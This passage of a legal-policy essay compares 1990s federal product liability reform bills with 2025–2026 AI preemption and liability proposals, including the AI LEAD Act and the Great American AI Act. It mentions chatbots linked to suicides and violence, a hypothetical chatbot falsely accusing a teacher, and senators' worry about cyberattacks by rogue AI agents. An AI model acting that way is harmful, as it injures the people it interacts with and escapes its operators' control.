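The Y2K Act used several of the 1996 Act's devices. According to Cohen's summary, punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence, and small defendants owed at most $250,000 in punitive damages or three times compensatory damages, whichever was less. In most cases defendants were liable only for their own share of the damages (several liability), with exceptions for intentional injury, knowing fraud and some cases in which a victim could not collect a wrongdoer's share. The last exception partly met Clinton's objection to the 1996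 Act. The Y2K Act also barred many tort claims for purely economic losses, such as lost profits, which the 1996 Act had not done.

But the Act excluded suits for personal injury and wrongful death. If a date error had shut down a hospital ventilator, the patient could have sued under ordinary state law. A shop whose cash registers failed would have faced the federal limits, although state law would still have governed most of its contract dispute with the supplier. Clinton's arguments about children, the elderly and dangerous products barely applied to commercial disputes like this, and he signed the bill.

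### The firearms law

Starting in 1998, New Orleans, Chicago and other cities sued gun makers over the costs of shootings, and the industry asked Congress for protection. An early bill, H.R. 2037, would have protected licensed manufacturers and sellers from state-law liability for harm caused by the "criminal, suicidal, negligent, or other unlawful misuse" of their products by others (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The House passed a later version in April 2003, and the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act became law in October 2005.

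The final Act bars most suits against gun and ammunition manufacturers and sellers over criminal or unlawful misuse. It also required courts to dismiss pending cases of this kind. A hunter injured by a rifle with a defective barrel can still sue under state law, but a shopkeeper shot in a robbery generally cannot sue the gun's manufacturer for supplying careless dealers. The exceptions include negligent entrustment and knowing violations of laws on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation helped cause the harm.

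### What passed and what failed

| Measure | Breadth | Kind of harm | Duration | What victims could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 Act (vetoed) | Most products | Injury, death, property damage | Permanent | Sue under state law, with federal limits |
| 1998 bill (blocked) | Most products, with exclusions | Injury, death, property damage | Permanent | Sue under state law, with fewer federal limits |
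| Aviation, 1994 | Small aircraft | Injury, death, property damage | Permanent | Sue the manufacturer for 18 years, and others after that |
| Biomaterials, 1998 | Suppliers to implant makers | Injury and death | Permanent | Sue the implant maker |
| Y2K, 1999 | Any industry, one computer problem | Mainly financial loss | Failures before 2003 | Sue with federal limits |
| Firearms, 2005 | Guns and ammunition | Injury, death, property damage | Permanent | Sue the shooter, or the industry under an exception |

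The four laws that passed were narrower than the two bills that failed. Three of them each covered a single industry and the Y2K Act covered a single problem, while both failed bills covered products in general. The Y2K Act was also temporary and excluded personal injury, but the other three laws had neither feature, so neither was necessary for passage.

Victims kept some remedy under all four laws, but its value varied. An implant patient could still sue the company that made the finished device. A shooting victim's claim against the shooter is often worthless, because few violent criminals can pay a large judgment. None of the four laws set up a compensation fund, as Congress had in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. That act sends most injured people first to a no-fault program, which is financed by a tax on vaccines and pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. Cohen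 notes that people dissatisfied with their award can still sue, subject to some limits.

The firearms law therefore only partly supports the explanation that narrow bills pass because they take little away from injured people. It covered one industry and barred a narrow type of claim, but it permanently closed off suits over deaths and serious injuries. It also had much broader support than the general bills. The Senate passed it 65–31, enough to defeat a filibuster, the House passed it 283–144, and the president was ready to sign it. In 1998, the possibility that gun makers would benefit had given some Democrats another reason to resist a general bill.

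A narrow subject did not guarantee success either. A 2003 bill to shield food companies from many liability suits never became law. In November 2002 Congress limited the liability of companies that made vaccine ingredients, apparently to stop suits over the preservative thimerosal, but it repealed the protection three months later.

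## AI liability bills and preemption proposals, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Congress began to debate whether federal law should override state law on artificial intelligence. Most of the proposals target state statutes written specifically for AI, such as those requiring developers to publish safety plans. They would mostly preserve general tort law, which allows, for example, the parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot to sue the company that made it. The 1996 Act, by contrast, would have limited suits under that law. A smaller group of AI bills would change liability law, usually in favor of injured people. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these measures.

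### Proposals to override state AI laws

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to that year's budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws and put no federal rules in their place, as Fu and Phillips-Robins explain in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025). The Senate voted it down 99–1 in July.

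President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Because a president cannot repeal state laws by order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones, so that states with such laws would lose some federal broadband funding. In a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung noted that the Commerce Department had missed its deadline. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act, which required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and within days the court blocked enforcement. These actions did not change the rules for ordinary injury suits.

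On March 20, 2026, the White House published a four-page framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their generally applicable laws. According to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, this exception would preserve negligence and product liability suits unless the state had amended the underlying laws to single out AI.

One part of the framework did affect tort law. States could not penalize a developer for a "third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Suppose a criminal uses a voice-cloning model to defraud a retired couple. State tort law has long held manufacturers responsible for defects that make foreseeable misuse more likely, but Just Security reads the framework as preventing the couple from holding the developer responsible. The 2005 firearms law gives gun makers a similar protection. But if "penalize"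 means only fines, the couple could still sue.

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, the first detailed bipartisan draft in the House. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. The draft defines development as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would override, among other laws, a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

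The draft would also require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow plans for preventing catastrophic harm, report serious safety incidents, and hire federally licensed auditors. They could be fined up to $1 million a day. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought this was too little, and the House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours. Some in the industry also had doubts about preemption. According to the Washington Legal Foundation commentary, the AI developer Anthropic argued that preemption should be "construed narrowly", with any ambiguity resolved in favor of the states.

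By September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so it was unclear whether an injured person could sue over a breach of the design duty, or whether the override would apply to injury suits. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators still disagreed over how far to go.

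### What the savings clauses protect

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft called the Trump America AI Act on March 18, two days before the White House framework. Under its broad savings clause, nothing in the bill would preempt any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law" (quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230*, 2026). Common law, which judges make in deciding cases, includes most tort law.

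The Great American AI Act has a similar clause for state laws "of general applicability" and for laws on how people deploy and use AI. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would not "abridge or alter state common-law remedies". *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of the sponsor, Congresswoman Lori Trahan, explicitly lists "product liability claims" among the remedies that would survive.

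These clauses protect judge-made law better than they protect statutes. Suppose a state court decides in an injury case that a developer was negligent in training a model on dangerous material. The Great American AI Act would not preempt that ruling, because negligence is a common-law claim. If the state legislature then made developers liable for the same conduct by statute, a developer could argue that the statute specifically regulates development and is therefore preempted. The draft's exception for laws on deployment might not cover the statute, because training happens before deployment.

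A savings clause also does not guarantee that existing law covers AI. In lawsuits over suicides and violence linked to chatbots, developers have argued that a chatbot is a service, so product liability law does not apply. They have also argued that they owe no duty of care to people who use chatbots for therapy. Just Security objects that the industry first cites general law as a reason not to pass AI statutes, then argues in court that general law does not apply. The White House framework might prevent a state legislature from settling the matter by declaring that AI systems are products.

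The Great American AI Act does contain one direct limit on injury suits. Auditors licensed under the act would be immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. This resembles the 1998 protection for suppliers of implant materials, because the injured person could still sue the company that made the product. But a careless auditor could contribute much more directly to the harm than a silicone supplier could. The supplier usually had no part in designing the implant, while an auditor's whole job is to judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

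### Bills on liability itself

In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the proposal closest in aim to the 1996 Act, a bill to limit AI developers' civil liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. According to NBC News, the bill would not have protected developers who acted recklessly or willfully. Lummis's office argued that "outdated liability rules discourage innovation", much as manufacturers had in the 1990s.

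Most of the other liability bills would make it easier to sue. The Blackburn draft would let people sue developers for negligence and breach of warranty, and under strict liability. It would also repeal Section 230, the federal law that protects internet services from liability for what their users post. In late September 2026, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, to give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

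On October 7 Trahan released her own liability draft, the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This is consistent with the earlier draft she sponsored, which preserved state product liability suits and overrode only AI-specific statutes.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are due to take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reported, citing Reuters, that they were preparing bills on company liability and independent testing.

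### The AI LEAD Act and the 1996 Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), S. 2937, is the most detailed of the formally introduced liability bills. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on September 29, 2025. The Blackburn draft later included very similar liability rules. The *AI LEAD Act* covers developers, who design or produce AI systems, and deployers, who use or operate them for themselves or others. A hospital that licenses a diagnostic system is a deployer.

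Much of its wording is close to the text that Congress passed in 1996:

| Subject | 1996 Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of unpredictable liability | Finding 5: to "the financial well-being of many individuals as well as entire industries" | Finding 3: to "the financial well-being of both individuals and entire industries" |
| Reason for a federal law | Finding 9: "to remove barriers to interstate commerce and to protect due process rights" | Finding 5: to "remove barriers to interstate commerce and protect individuals' due process rights" |
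| Carelessness | Seller liable if it "failed to exercise reasonable care" | Developer liable if it "failed to exercise reasonable care" |
| Express warranty | Seller liable if the product "failed to conform to the warranty" | Developer liable if the product "failed to conform to the warranty" |
| Intended use | A use "intended by the manufacturer" is not misuse or alteration | A use "intended by the developer" is not misuse or substantial modification |
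| Deadline | 2 years after the person discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause | 4 years, with the same test |
| Defendant out of reach or unable to pay | Seller takes the manufacturer's place | Deployer may take the developer's place |
| Earlier injuries | Covered if the suit began on or after enactment | Covered if the suit began on or after enactment |

The 1996 bill and the AI LEAD Act often use similar words to different effect. The 1996 bill used tests for carelessness and warranty to protect retailers and other sellers, who could have faced strict liability in many states. In the AI LEAD Act, similar tests are two of the ways to hold a developer liable.

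The rule on intended use also has a new purpose in the AI LEAD Act. Section 105 of the 1996 Act would have reduced an injured person's damages by the share of the harm caused by misuse or alteration of the product. The rule would have stopped a manufacturer from claiming that reduction for a use it had intended. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system, or intentionally misuses it and so causes harm, would be liable as if it were the developer. The rule would protect deployers that use the system as its developer intended.

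The AI LEAD Act reverses the 1996 Act on the main points. The 1996 Act would have created no right to sue in federal court, while section 301 of the new bill would let injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General sue there. The 1996 Act would have left the liability standard for manufacturers to state law, but the AI LEAD Act would make developers strictly liable for a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if they had "exercised all possible care". The new bill has no cap on punitive damages and no statute of repose.

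A court could consider a developer's compliance with safety regulations, but compliance would not protect the developer from liability. Violating an applicable safety rule would automatically make the product defective with respect to the risks that the rule addressed. Manufacturers in the 1980s had asked Congress to make compliance a defense.

The AI LEAD Act sets a federal floor. Section 304 displaces state law "only where State law conflicts" with the bill, and it lets states adopt stronger protections. This preemption is also one-way, but it favors injured people, so a defender of the 1996 Act could raise Clinton's objection against it. The effect on state law might be small, because the federal claim would exist alongside state claims. A state with a two-year deadline for suing could probably keep it, and someone who missed that deadline could still bring the federal claim.

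The bill's treatment of shared fault is less clear. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, each could be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That wording is contradictory, because liability for only one's own portion is several, not joint. If the developer is insolvent, a separate rule allows the deployer to be held liable instead, so the victim would often be protected anyway.

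The textual overlap does not prove that the drafters copied the 1996 Act. Other federal bills of the 1990s had similar rules on sellers and deadlines, and the American Legislative Exchange Council's model product liability act is another possible common source. The drafters clearly used some other material, because the AI LEAD Act's rules on defective design closely follow the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which came after the 1996 Act. The similar findings are harder to explain by a shared legal tradition, because they are political statements, not standard rules of tort law. They suggest that the drafters consulted the 1996 Act or a related text.

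### References to the earlier bills

Jamie Lanphear, a product liability lawyer at Reed Smith, mentioned the earlier federal campaign in a December 2025 analysis of the AI LEAD Act. Lanphear wrote that a federal law setting uniform, substantive product liability rules appeared "unprecedented", although opponents had filibustered an attempt "forty some years ago". Lanphear expected the new bill to fail in its current form as well.

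This account omits the 1996 Act, which both chambers passed. The date best fits S. 2760, which the Senate set aside in 1986, but the failed cloture votes came in 1992 and 1994. Lanphear's main point is still defensible, because the 1996 Act set no general test for when a product is defective. But the comparison with the 1980s is incomplete as a prediction, because a bill that reached the president is better evidence of what Congress might pass than one that stalled in the Senate.

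Fu and Phillips-Robins studied past cases to learn when Congress overrides state law on new technologies. Their cases include aviation, nutrition labels, vehicle emissions, genetically modified food, drugs and nuclear power. They do not discuss the product liability bills. They found that Congress usually replaces the state rules it preempts with a federal rule, and that major preemption laws have typically had bipartisan support. The 1996 Act did include federal rules, but these mainly limited what injured people could recover. Some Democrats supported it, but too few to override a veto.

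### How far the comparison holds

The 1990s bills and the AI proposals raise the same question of whether Congress should override state law for companies that sell nationally. Obernolte and Trahan made the familiar argument for national rules when they wrote that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines." This argument applies at least as well to AI as to machine tools, because an AI model can spread across the country even faster.

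In 2025, there was little evidence that state AI laws conflicted. Fu and Phillips-Robins reported that 41 states had passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. For example, 22 states had banned the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images. Only Colorado had imposed broad duties on developers. California and New York have since passed safety laws for the most advanced models, and Illinois has passed a similar bill. The Great American AI Act borrows heavily from all three, which suggests that their requirements are fairly similar.

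Even a serious conflict among AI statutes would not show that differences in state tort law are a problem. The Great American AI Act would leave in place all the differences that manufacturers complained about in the 1990s. McGuireWoods warned companies not to assume that the draft would simplify state law, particularly for product liability.

Clinton's objection that the 1996 Act's preemption was one-way applies more directly to the White House framework, which would displace protective state laws and offer few federal protections in return, mostly for children. The phrase "undue burden" comes from constitutional cases in which courts weigh a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. Just Security points out that the framework would have courts consider the burden on AI without weighing any benefit to the state's residents.

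The objection is weaker against the draft Great American AI Act, which would turn leading state safety laws into national requirements that state attorneys general could enforce. But it still applies in part. California's training data law covers small developers, which the draft would exempt. The draft would also replace part of California's law requiring labels on AI-generated images, audio and video with voluntary federal standards, and states could not keep stricter rules on model development during the three years.

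The analogy with the 1990s reforms fails most clearly when an AI proposal does not affect injury suits. Clinton's objections about joint liability and punitive damages do not apply to a bill that overrides a state reporting requirement but preserves tort law. They would apply to a bill that limited damages, and to some extent to one like Lummis's that protected developers from suits.

The 1996 Act might not have covered AI software. It defined a product as an "object, substance, mixture, or raw material in a gaseous, liquid, or solid state" that was deliverable and intended for sale or lease. A self-driving car or surgical robot would have fit this definition. A chatbot used over the internet is a doubtful case, especially since courts traditionally treated software as a service. However, Lanphear notes that some recent decisions have allowed product liability claims over AI.

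The 1996 Act also covered fewer types of harm, namely physical injury, illness, death and property damage. The AI LEAD Act adds financial and reputational injury, emotional distress and highly offensive "distortion of a person's behavior", a category whose meaning Lanphear questions. If a chatbot falsely accused a teacher of a crime and the teacher lost their job, the AI LEAD Act could apply. The 1996 Act would not have limited the teacher's suit, even if a court had considered the chatbot a product.
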